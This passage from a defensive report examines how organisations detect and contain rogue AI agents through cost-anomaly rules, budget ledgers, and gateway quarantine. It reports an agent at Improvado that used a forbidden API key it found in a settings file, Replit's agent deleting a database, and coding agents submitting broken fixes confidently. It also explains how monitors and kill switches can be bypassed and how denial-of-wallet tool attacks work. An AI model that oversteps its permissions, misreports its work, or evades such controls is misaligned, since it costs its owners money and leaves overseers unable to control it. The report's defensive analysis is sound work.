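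Canale and Soulis also checked Agent Detector against the AI tools present on the laptop, and all nine results matched what they expected. The expected results came from a separate script that reads the same kinds of records, so the script and Agent Detector could miss the same tools.

A proposed field study would run Agent Detector silently on a group of employees' laptops for a few weeks, with the program reporting only totals. The study would measure how common unregistered agents are, what share of them are home-made, and how often the program flags ordinary software. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the laptops by other means, because the program's totals can't include agents it missed. A second proposal is to record real agents working on a fixed set of tasks. The recordings would show how much of the time an agent has an identifiable connection or a shell, and would include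 the streamed replies that the synthetic agents never received.

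## Unusual token use as a warning sign

Scans of a laptop can miss an agent that runs for a few seconds between them, but the agent still uses model tokens, which are billed. If its calls pass through the organisation's gateway, the gateway keeps a record of them after the agent stops. Some companies therefore look for misbehaving agents by checking for unusual token use, much as a bank looks for stolen cards by checking for unusual purchases. This works best for runaway agents, which by definition waste tokens.

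### What consumption data contain

Cloudflare's gateway records requests, model tokens, cost, errors and responses served from its cache. It also estimates how many sessions each user had, where a session is a group of requests for the same piece of work. SecureAuth, which sells identity software, shows the cost, model tokens, duration and number of requests for a typical session. It calculates cost from list prices, so its cost figures can differ from the bill.

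These measures help detect different problems. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call makes many requests and may also produce many errors, while an agent that has started to read very long documents uses more input tokens per request.

Most of an agent's cost comes from input. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 coding tasks and found that input dominated the cost because the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the arithmetic. If the first prompt has P model tokens and each tool result adds T more, the total input over N calls is:

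N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 2,000 model tokens, each call returns a result of 1,000, and every new call resends the prompt and all earlier results. Ten calls then use 65,000 model tokens of input, while 100 calls use 5.15 million, about 79 times as much. Bills usually grow more slowly than this because many providers charge less for repeated input and some agents shorten their history, but a long loop can still make a session very expensive.

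### From a monthly bill to a named session

A monthly total can easily hide such a session. If a company spends $20,000 a month on models, a run that costs $50 instead of the expected $5 adds about 0.2% to the bill. The people who read the bill may also not know what to look for. Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, says security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance departments rarely review how agents work.

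Small charges can also add up unnoticed. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes how his coding agent went into a loop on a computer at home while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days, and he had paid almost $500 before he noticed. His earlier spending had been low, so comparing the new charges with it would have exposed the problem within a day or so.

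That comparison requires knowing whose spending it is. If requests carry no identity, Cloudflare groups them under one anonymous identifier. Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the logistics company Flexport, says in Cloudflare's announcement that shared API keys make it "almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service". An organisation can have each program label its own requests, or make callers sign in so that the gateway attaches a verified user ID. The label is weaker evidence, since a program could presumably send any name.

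Two very different users can share one verified identity. If a clerk's home-built invoice agent signs in as the clerk, the gateway builds a single baseline of token use from the agent's runs and the clerk's own chats.

### Cloudflare's rule

Cloudflare added automatic flagging to its gateway in August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights* (2026). The rule uses percentiles. An account's 95th percentile is the cost that 95% of its sessions don't exceed. Cloudflare flags a session only if it meets both of these conditions:

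- It costs more than twice the account's own 95th percentile over the last 30 days.
- It costs more than the 99th percentile of all sessions in the organisation.

*Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) explains how Cloudflare chose these numbers from its own internal traffic, where the 99th percentile was $200 and most sessions cost well under $10. The feature gives an administrator a list of sessions to look into, but it doesn't block anyone or judge intent.

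Lu and colleagues argue that a fixed dollar threshold would fail, giving the example of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50. The agent's 95th percentile is $5, so the session easily meets the first condition, which requires more than $10. But Cloudflare's rule also requires more than $200, so it would raise no alert unless the agent spent more than 40 times its usual amount.

The dollar floor prevents an alert when an account that normally spends a cent spends a dime, which also reduces the administrator's work. Only about 1% of sessions can exceed the 99th percentile, so a company with 10,000 sessions a month would get at most about 100 alerts.

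Ignoring an extra $45 is sensible if the company only wants to control its bill. The spending floor is harder to justify as a security measure, because a session's cost is a poor measure of the damage done. An agent that has started copying a customer database might well spend $50 doing it.

The floor also depends on what everyone else at the company spends. At a company whose 99th percentile is $20, the same $50 session would trigger an alert. If that company then hired a team of developers with expensive coding agents, the percentile could rise past $50, and the session would no longer trigger an alert even though the small agent's behaviour hadn't changed. A lower floor for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs would probably help, but it would also produce more alerts.

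Cloudflare's dashboard also counts "users to review", who are users whose cost is at least twice the median user's. This count has no $200 minimum, but it compares users with one another rather than with their own past usage, so it mostly picks out heavy users.

Because the rule scores one session at a time, it can miss an agent that starts too many sessions. Suppose the $5 agent summarises support tickets every three hours, at a cost of $40 a day. If a fault makes it start every ten minutes, it will cost $720 a day, but the rule won't flag any of the sessions because each one still costs $5.

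The baseline also moves. An agent that runs eight times a day has 240 sessions in 30 days, and the 95th percentile of their cost jumps once more than 12 of them are expensive. If flagged sessions count towards the baseline, an agent that begins to spend $500 a session will look normal again before the end of the second day. The moving baseline can't distinguish a new job from a persistent fault, though Lu and colleagues present it as an advantage because it adapts when an account's work changes.

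### AWS's thresholds

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests different thresholds for different faults. As a starting point, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* would raise an alert in these cases:

- Model tokens reach five times the session average, which suggests a reasoning loop.
- Tool calls reach three times their usual rate.
- An agent's stored memory doubles within an hour.
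- The cost of a workflow that involves several agents reaches twice its historical average.

AWS advises first collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline, because a baseline built on less data produces false alarms and people stop trusting it. AWS calls the thresholds reasonable but gives no measurements to support them.

The table applies both companies' rules to invented sessions, on the assumption that Cloudflare's floor is $200 and that cost rises in proportion to model tokens.

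| What happens | Cloudflare's rule | AWS's five times the session average |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that always spends $5 spends $50 | No alert | Alert |
| An account that always spends 1 cent spends $5 | No alert | Alert |
| A developer with an average of $50 and a 95th percentile of $90 spends $210 | Alert | No alert |
| A developer with an average of $150 and a 95th percentile of $300 spends $550 | No alert | No alert |
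| A $5 agent runs 144 times a day instead of eight | No alert | No alert, though the limit on tool calls might catch it |

AWS's rule catches the $50 session that Cloudflare's misses, but it also reports the account that spent $5. Neither rule reports the heavy user's $550 session, so someone who stole that developer's credentials could spend a lot without triggering either rule.

AWS also recommends statistical bands, with a warning at two standard deviations from the expected value and a critical alert at three. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity normally varies. The bands can be too narrow for an agent whose costs vary little. If its sessions cost $5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, a session costing $5.31 would trigger a critical alert.

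AWS suggests a separate monitor on each agent's share of the bill to detect slow increases. This could catch an agent that runs too often, if the organisation has tagged its costs by agent.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

Any rule that flags unusual token use relies on three assumptions, each of which sometimes fails: misbehaviour changes the agent's token use, normal use is stable enough for the change to stand out, and the gateway handles all of the agent's calls.

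An agent can misbehave without noticeably changing its token use. In the example of the forged notice of new bank details, the invoice agent was going to read the PDF anyway. Replacing the supplier's account number takes perhaps one more tool call and 500 more tokens, which would cost half a cent at $10 per million. The company could then send its next payment to a criminal.

Misbehaviour can even reduce token use, for instance if the agent skips its checks. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that confidently submit fixes that don't work. Across 200 combinations of model and task, these silent failures had a weak negative correlation with run length (−0.26), whereas an alarm for high token use needs a positive one.

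Unusual token use works best as a warning sign when an agent is stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing would end. The researchers confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and nearly all could use up the owner's budget for model calls. In one loop, the agent keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can read, with no limit on attempts.

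An early warning about a loop can save money. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) looked at failed runs in which a monitor had given a warning. On average, the agents used between 47% and 64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on the difficulty of the task, so stopping the runs at that point would have saved about half the cost.

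But some loops are too fast for a person to stop. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted value and ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. An administrator who checked a list of unusual sessions the next morning would have been too late to stop it, so fast loops need a hard spending cap.

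Token use may not be the best signal even for detecting loops. *Confident and Wrong* also tested a rule that flags any sequence of three commands that an agent repeats at least three times. The rule caught every task on which Google's Gemini never submitted an answer, and it raised no false alarms on the two other models. It needs a record of the agent's commands but no baseline.

To catch misbehaviour that uses few tokens, an organisation has to measure something more directly related to the harm. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing measures to suit the agent's job, such as outgoing emails for a customer support agent or database queries for a data analysis agent. For the invoice agent, an obvious measure would be the number of changes to bank details. That number is normally zero, so a single change would stand out.

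### How much normal use varies

Agents can use very different amounts of model tokens on the same job. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each coding task. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks ten times and found that the highest input token count for a task was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

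Cloudflare's rule allows for ordinary variation of this size because it doubles the 95th percentile, which already reflects an account's more expensive sessions. It doesn't allow for the extremes, and new kinds of task are a bigger problem than repeated ones. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) predicted what a coding agent would spend on a task it hadn't attempted before, with a typical error of 161%. A single trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. Reducing a full specification to a plain description also raised token use by about 30%.

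Changing the model can make an old baseline useless. On the same tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similar effect with a monitor that learns from an agent's text and actions. When Dubey trained the monitor on healthy runs of one model and used it on another model doing a matching task, it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs and was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. It worked well again after retraining on the new model.

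Agents with a narrow job are much more predictable. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that summarises tickets every three hours as "tight and consistent", whereas people's use is messy. A baseline is therefore most informative for small, repetitive agents, but their unusual sessions are also the least likely to reach $200. Even these agents have legitimate busy days. For example, the invoice agent will use more tokens after a long holiday, when a week of invoices is waiting.

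### An agent that switched keys

The gateway misses calls made to local models or through unapproved relays, and an agent that finds another credential can bypass the gateway on its own.

Improvado, a marketing data software company, reported that roughly this happened while its staff were testing agents on simulated customer service tasks. The tests were supposed to run within a subscription the company already paid for, and the agent's instructions included one line prohibiting it from using a particular API key.

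One night an agent at Improvado couldn't complete a run by the intended route. It found a forbidden API key in a settings file on the computer and rewrote its test program to call the same models with that key. The provider charged for each call, and that night's calls cost $1,768. Five test runs cost $4,167 in total, or 94% of the key's spending that month. Improvado had no alert on the key and learned of the problem from the bill.

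The agent was rogue by the scope criterion because it used something its owner had told it not to use. The case also illustrates how cost can rise without a matching rise in token use. Improvado says the agent was doing the same work with the same models, so it may have used no more model tokens than usual. A monitor that only counted the agent's model tokens might have missed the change, while one that compared the key's spending with its own history would probably have detected it that night. After the company removed the key from the file, the key's spending fell from about $278 a day to less than $2.

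Cloudflare's rule would have helped only if calls with that key went through the gateway. Even then, it might not have triggered, depending on how the gateway divided the night into sessions. Nine equal sessions would have cost about $196 each, just under the rule's $200 threshold.

Because 161 scripts shared the key, Improvado could tell from the bill that something was wrong but not which script was responsible. It had to work that out from logs and calendars. It now recommends a separate key for each task and alerts on hourly spending, since a monthly alert is unlikely to go off early in the month. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this account, and it helps Improvado sell a product that promises enforced limits for agents. However, the incident is fairly embarrassing for the company, which makes it less likely to be invented.

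### Fifty false alarms for one rogue session

Rogue sessions are presumably rare, so a cost detector has the same problem with false alarms as the behavioural rules on laptops. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation has 10,000 sessions in a month and one of them is rogue. Its detector has an 80% chance of flagging a rogue session and flags 0.5% of normal ones.

- Expected correct alerts: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
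- Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Precision: 0.8 / (0.8 + 50) ≈ 1.6%

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need more than eight hours a month to have an 80% chance of finding the rogue session. Some organisations would accept that workload. The greater danger is that after 40 harmless alerts the analyst does not check the next one carefully.

For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one normal session in 12,500. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since even a 100% rate would raise precision only to about 2%.

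A second check on each alert can remove some false alarms. *LumiMAS* (2025) describes a monitoring system in which an AI agent reviews the logs flagged by a detector that uses less compute. The review cut the false alarm rate by about 60% on average, but the system missed slightly more real anomalies. In the example, the same reduction would leave about 20 false alarms, and precision would still be below 4%.

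If one session in 100 were rogue, the same detector would have a precision of about 62%, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how common rogue sessions are in ordinary companies. Some false alarms would still be useful. Lu and colleagues mention a developer who pastes a whole codebase into every prompt, which isn't a security problem but is worth correcting.

### Tests of related methods

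No independent evaluation of cost-based detection of rogue agents appears to exist. Cloudflare and AWS, which both sell services that apply cost thresholds, haven't published detection or false alarm rates for them. The closest research either tests cost limits against a different problem or tests other signals.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied malicious tools that run up a victim's bill. Such a tool returns a plausible but padded answer and prompts the agent to call it again, so the victim pays to resend the padding at every turn. Of 69 attack sessions, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while all nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents or less. This gap is encouraging, but nine normal sessions are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and an attack designed to waste money is the easiest kind for a cost limit to catch. When the tool adjusted its answers to avoid suspicion, only five of 14 sessions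 cost more than 10 cents.

Another rule flags a session when the input grows too quickly from one call to the next. In testing, it raised two false alarms in 1,050 normal runs, or 0.19%. At that rate, the organisation in the example would get about 19 false alarms a month instead of 50.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues trained detectors on records from two multi-agent systems, using 16 features that included token use, delays and the number of steps. On the larger dataset, a detector trained only on normal runs found 96% of the anomalies, and 98% of its alerts were correct.

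That precision wouldn't carry over to an ordinary company, because most of the runs in the dataset were anomalous. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about nine of 271 normal runs, or 3.3%, which would mean about 330 false alarms in 10,000 normal sessions. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers counted a run as anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, and this can nearly be worked out from the number of steps. Features such as the number of tool calls and steps influenced the results most. The anomalies the detectors missed were mainly short runs that took a wrong path without looping or producing an error.

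Dubey's results show a similar pattern. In sets of real agent runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the set, but at most 20% of cases in which an agent had received the wrong document. On an outside collection of safe and unsafe runs, it flagged about half of the runs in which an agent used excessive privileges and 4% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. Those monitors had access to the agent's actions and the text it produced, which is much more information than a record of its token use.

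## Budgets and quotas as hard limits

A hard limit stops a run automatically once the agent has used a set amount of money, model tokens, calls or time. An alert about unusual token use leaves the agent running until someone responds. A hard limit also requires no baseline of normal use and no judgement about whether the agent is rogue. A working limit of $200 would have stopped the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in less than an hour.

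The drawback of hard limits is that they stop busy agents as well as broken ones. A limit that is too low interrupts real work, whereas a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

### What each limit leaves open

A limit can apply to a single call, a run, an agent, a user or a day. The amounts in this table are invented.

| Limit on | Example | What it doesn't bound |
|---|---|---|
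| One call | 16,000 model tokens per reply | The number of calls, and the input that each call sends again |
| One run | $5 for a batch of invoices | The number of runs |
| One agent | $300 for the invoice agent | Calls the agent makes with another key, or through helpers that have their own identities |
| One user | $20 for the clerk and her agents | The total across all users, and agents that run under service accounts |
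| One day | $100 | The total over a month, or two days' money spent in the minutes around midnight |

In tests of a malicious tool, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Max Tokens*, 2026) capped each model reply at 16,384 tokens. The agents still wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per task, depending on the model and the set of tasks, because they made several calls. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) notes that providers of reasoning models also bill for hidden reasoning, which a limit on the reply may not cover.

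A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on spending. Khan gave several agent frameworks the same looping task and a budget of about half a cent. Frameworks that limited only the number of steps spent up to 13.95 times the budget, because a step has no fixed cost.

A limit per run doesn't help when a fault starts an agent every ten minutes, because each $5 run looks normal. A daily limit of $100 would stop the agent after 20 runs, or a little over three hours. A limit per user would stop it too, but if the agent shares a clerk's allowance, she can't use her own chat assistant for the rest of the day.

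Companies therefore need several limits at once. Zhang and colleagues, who studied malicious tools that run up a victim's bill, suggest that the model provider set a limit for the whole account and the company divide it among its applications. Users could then set tighter limits for their own tasks. The tightest limit would apply, and nobody could raise a limit set by someone with more authority.

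### A catalogue of 63 overruns

In June 2026, Khan, an independent researcher, published a catalogue of budget overruns by agents, drawn from public bug reports for agent software on GitHub. Khan selected projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Searches for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidate reports, of which Khan kept 110. Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, from 21 projects and the years 2023 to 2026. Most of the others are requests for budget controls or admissions by developers that a control is missing or broken.

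Khan sorted all 110 reports by mechanism:

- Retry loops: 27
- Costs that users couldn't see properly: 22
- Conversations that grew too long: 13
- Growth in stored data: 13
- No budget control in the software: 12
- Work handed to several agents at once: 11
- Settings that the software silently ignored: 6
- Images and other media: 6

In one of the stranger cases, a component meant to observe an agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. The groups overlap, and a second rater who independently sorted the reports agreed with Khan only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

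The catalogue's headline kappa is much higher, at 0.84, but it measures agreement on different labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request or developer's statement. Under Khan's labels, 82 of the 110 reports are bugs. The figure of 63 comes from a separate grouping, so the high kappa doesn't directly support it.

The reported losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 for one user, makes up most of the total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of the report, but Khan found no case in which they stopped an overrun before it cost a user money. The method almost guarantees that result, because people rarely file bug reports when they haven't lost money.

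The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, and Khan doesn't claim that it does. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for complaints about costs and found relevant reports in 12 of them. That suggests the problem is widespread among popular projects, but only one person classified the reports, and a single user's report was enough to count a project with thousands of users.

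### Ten workers and one budget

A simple budget check can fail when several workers share the budget, even if the code looks correct. Suppose a company has a cap of $100 and has spent $95. Ten workers are each about to make a call that costs $4. Each one checks the total, sees that $5 is left and goes ahead. The total doesn't change until a call finishes, so all ten pass the check:

$95 + 10 × $4 = $135

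The solution is to reserve money before the call and settle afterwards. Each worker asks a ledger to set aside the most that its call could cost, and the ledger agrees only if:

settled spending + outstanding reservations + new reservation ≤ cap

The ledger has to check the total and record the reservation in one indivisible step, so that no other worker can read the old total before it is updated. The first worker reserves $4, which brings the committed total to $99. The second worker's reservation would bring it to $103, so the ledger rejects it, and rejects the other eight for the same reason. If the first call costs only $3, the ledger records $98 as spent and releases the remaining dollar.

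Khan tested this with three workers and a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. Without reservations, all three workers ran and exceeded the budget in all 30 trials, spending 69 units each time. With reservations, they never exceeded it. The trials were nearly identical, so they amount to a single demonstration, but the failure follows from the arithmetic anyway.

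Reservations can leave part of a budget unused, because nobody knows in advance how long a reply will be. In Khan's test, each worker had to reserve 31 units. Two reservations would have come to 62, so only one worker ran, although two calls would have used only 46. Khan's standard method reserves about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. In a live trial with a cap of five cents, an agent finished 22 of 40 tasks and the ledger refused the other 18, with almost a cent still unspent.

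Some budget tools check the cost only after a call returns. In Khan's tests, LiteLLM's gateway and a cost-tracking add-on each let through one call too many before refusing the next.

Programmers can also forget to make the reservation. Khan's library for the programming language Rust makes the compiler reject a program that copies a budget or reuses one it has already divided among workers. Khan acknowledges that a correctly written counter in Python keeps to the cap just as well.

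### The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy*

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete agent system built around reservation and settlement. A trusted program, the host, splits each task into fixed subtasks. For the invoice agent, these might be finding the purchase order and then drafting the invoice. Every call to a model or tool passes through the host's gateway, and the agent can't alter the subtasks or the ledger.

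The ledger works as follows:

1. The host sets a cap on model tokens for the whole run and puts 10% of it in a recovery pool.
2. When a subtask is ready to start, the host gives it a budget once only. The host takes an estimate near the upper end of what ordinary runs needed, or the size of the first request if that is larger, and adds 2%.
3. Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough for the input and the longest reply it allows.
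4. After the call, the gateway charges the actual use and returns the rest to the subtask's budget.
5. The host checks the business records to see whether the subtask is complete, without relying on the agent's word. If it is, the unused budget returns to the general pool and the next subtask can start.

Here is the ledger for a run with an invented cap of 1,000,000 model tokens:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask's budget | General pool | Recovery pool |
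|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| A subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The gateway reserves for a call | 0 | 36,000 | 164,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The call uses 22,000 | 22,000 | 0 | 178,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The host confirms completion | 22,000 | 0 | 0 | 878,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to 1,000,000. Model tokens only move from one column to another, so the run can't exceed its cap unless the provider charges more for a call than the gateway reserved. If that happens, the gateway ends the run.

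A subtask that uses up its budget stops. The host may let it continue from the recovery pool, but it allows only three of these attempts in the whole run and never refills the pool. Restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't give it a new budget. This closes a loophole in simpler systems, where every retry starts with a new budget.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no ledger. In normal conditions, the ledger did little harm. With a Qwen model, both agents completed 76% of the tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. With a DeepSeek model, the agent with the ledger completed 86% of the tasks and the agent without it completed 83%.

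The researchers then simulated three kinds of attack that waste model tokens. At the highest intensity with Qwen, the results were:

- **Very long tool results.** The agent without a ledger used about 913,000 model tokens per task. The ledger cut this by 77%, and the success rate was three percentage points lower.
- **Padding that stays in the conversation.** The ledger cut use from about 275,000 to 213,000, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% without the ledger.
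- **False error messages.** The ledger cut use by just 5%, from about 218,000 to 207,000. The agent completed 48% of tasks, compared with 43% without it.

The agent in the comparison had no token budget, so the tests don't show how much of the saving a plain cap would have achieved. They do suggest that the recovery pool helps. Across all attack intensities, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the pool and 21% to 31% without it.

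This design also needs tasks that somebody can divide up in advance and whose completion a database can confirm, so it suits invoice processing but not open-ended research.

### Denial of wallet

The attacks in those tests are forms of denial of wallet, in which an outsider makes somebody else's agent run up costs. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for what they use. The attacker only needs to control something the agent reads, such as the replies from an outside tool, and doesn't need a password or private data. Zhou and colleagues connect the problem to "Unbounded Consumption", the tenth entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications, which is separate from the list that contains "Rogue Agents".

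Zhou and colleagues found that output rose by between 66 and 658 times across six models. In the most extreme case, the average went from 87 tokens per task to 57,255. The agents still completed most tasks correctly, so a user who looked only at the answer would have noticed nothing. These multiples come from a simulator and from simple tasks with one tool, where normal token use was very low. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises an experiment on working installations of the OpenClaw agent, in which token use rose by up to nine times. Failed attacks could use more tokens than successful ones because the agent kept retrying.

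In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the median attack session cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. A thousand median sessions would cost about $715, so the damage depends heavily on how often the agent uses the malicious tool. An agent without caps could lose more, because the researchers capped turns and spending. The 14,293-fold amplification they report compares a session's total input with the input of its first call, not its cost with that of a normal session.

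Monitors that look for harmful content rarely catch these attacks, because the text contains nothing obviously harmful. Those that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Caps on model tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack usually still worked and used as much of the allowance as it could, so a higher cap lets an attacker run up a higher cost.

Zhang and colleagues combined limits on input size, input growth between calls, the number of tool calls and total cost. Applied to recordings of 41 attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three levels of strictness tested. In 25 live sessions, they stopped 23 attacks before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two. The researchers also constructed attacks to stay below particular thresholds. One reached 10.5 cents against a limit of 10, because the limit only blocks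 the next call and can't undo the last one.

An organisation can also make each call cheaper by shortening the agent's history. Keeping every old tool result in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. On tasks that needed earlier results, however, agents with summaries succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts, while agents whose old results had been deleted succeeded in four.

It's unclear how many agents already have such protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and related software and found visible safeguards in only 71. But they argue that limits belong in the program that runs the agent, and a scan of tool servers would miss them.

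### Stopping the wrong work

Tight limits can stop legitimate work midway. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls, the limit interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows they tried, which needed eight to 12 steps. In another test, an agent with a fixed limit of 10 cents completed 13 of 24 workflows, and the limit interrupted nine of the others.

The researchers then let the budget grow to 13 and later 16 cents, but only after the host had verified that the agent was making progress. The agent completed 22 workflows with no interruptions, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Linking money to verified progress is sensible, since a looping agent wouldn't get a larger budget. But the test didn't compare this approach with a flat limit of 16 cents, which might have let many of the same workflows finish simply because it was higher.

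An interruption can also leave work half done. If the invoice agent reaches its limit after it has updated a supplier's address in the purchasing system but before it has updated the accounting system, the two records disagree. Chen and colleagues' host checks which actions took effect before it allows a retry. If a cap only cuts off the model, somebody has to do that check by hand.

### Harm within the budget

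Hard limits cap how long a rogue agent can run and how much it can spend. They are almost enough to deal with a runaway agent that is only wasteful, and they give an agent searching for a way around a restriction fewer attempts.

Budgets and quotas do much less to stop an agent that causes harm with a single permitted action. Any budget that lets the invoice agent process one invoice also lets it replace a supplier's bank details. The command that Replit's agent used to delete Jason Lemkin's database would presumably have fit within a similarly small budget.

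Quotas can still help if they count something closer to the harm. A company could allow an agent to delete ten records per run, or to draft up to 5,000 euros of payments a day. An agent that misread "clean old items" would then delete ten records instead of the whole table. The right quota for changes to bank details is probably zero, which is the same as removing the permission.

The limit also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't bypass it. Improvado's agent got around a rule about which key to use because another key was in a settings file. An agent could similarly get around a cap in its own code, but Khan notes that a program can't bypass a cap on the provider's servers. If each key has its own small cap at the provider, an agent that finds another key gains only what is left under that key's cap.

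## What to do with an agent once it is found

A spending cap stops an agent automatically, but when a scan or an alert finds one, somebody has to choose a response, often before they know what the agent has been doing. A weak response may let damage continue, while a drastic one may delay payments to suppliers if the agent turns out to be a useful script written by a clerk.

### Six responses

The table lists the main responses, from the mildest to the most severe.

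| Response | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the user | The user learns the policy and whom to ask | The agent and all its access |
| Register the agent | The agent gets an owner and a stated purpose | Its access, until somebody reviews it |
| Narrow its permissions | The agent loses access that its job doesn't need | Any harm it can do with the rest |
| Quarantine it | A reversible block stops some or all of its access during a review | Whatever the block doesn't cover |
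| Revoke its credentials | The agent can't use them to get new access | Access tokens it already holds, and other credentials |
| End its processes | The program stops running | Its credentials, scheduled restarts and copies elsewhere |

The first three are usually enough for a shadow agent in harmless use, such as the clerk's invoice script. Someone tells the clerk about the policy and enters the script in the registry, and an administrator replaces the borrowed access with an account that can do only this job. The company might instead decide that it doesn't need the script. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems, which organisations phased out, replaced, or kept, managed by the IT department or a business unit.

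An agent that is causing damage needs a faster response, and the order of severity is a poor guide to which step to take first. Suppose the invoice agent starts replacing suppliers' bank details. The company should first hold payments to the affected suppliers and disable the agent's account in the purchasing system, which stops further changes through that account wherever the program is running. Then it can end the script and revoke the other credentials. If there is time, someone should save the agent's conversation with the model before ending the script, because investigators will need it to find out whether an attacker caused the changes.

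Ending an agent's process can disrupt other work. Some coding assistants run inside a process that the code editor VS Code shares among its extensions, so ending that process would also stop the developer's other extensions.

Quarantine is most useful when nobody yet knows whether the agent is harmful. It restricts the agent during the investigation, and the organisation can lift it if the suspicion was wrong.

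### Quarantine at the gateway

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, builds quarantine from two rules on its gateway. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that the Rogue Agent Detection policy flags risky behaviour, while the Agent Kill Switch policy blocks an agent that a person has decided to contain. An administrator applies both to each model proxy, a point on the gateway through which agents call a model. The sequence is as follows:

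1. The organisation registers each agent and sets up its identity system to include the agent's identifier, and the identity of the person it is acting for, in the agent's access tokens.
2. When the agent calls a model, the gateway verifies the access token. Both policies then read the agent's identifier from the same claim, for example the "sub" inside "act".
3. The detection policy looks for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection, which means text that tries to give the model new instructions. An administrator can describe other problems in words.
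4. The policy flags the agent. By default, it then waits an hour before it repeats an alert about the same agent and problem.
5. A person reads the history of flags and either dismisses them, quarantines the agent or leaves it in the queue.
6. The kill switch refuses the quarantined agent's calls at every model proxy where an administrator has applied it.
7. If the agent turns out to be safe, a person restores its access. The audit log records both the quarantine and the restoration.

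The detection policy and the kill switch need to identify agents by the same claim because the kill switch requires an exact match. If they used different claims, a person could quarantine the flagged name without blocking anything. Blocking an identifier that two agents share stops both.

No agent enters quarantine automatically, so a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt any work. But an agent flagged at two in the morning keeps its access until someone reads the flag. MuleSoft says that a mistaken quarantine takes seconds to undo, but its documentation gives no figures for how often the flags are right.

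### What the block leaves untouched

MuleSoft's kill switch only blocks an agent's access to models. An agent can sometimes act without that access, although MuleSoft says that quarantine "stops the agent from acting".

Despite the block, the agent may still be able to reach a model through a proxy without the kill switch, on the user's own computer, or with a provider's API key that it finds in a settings file, as the agent at Improvado did.

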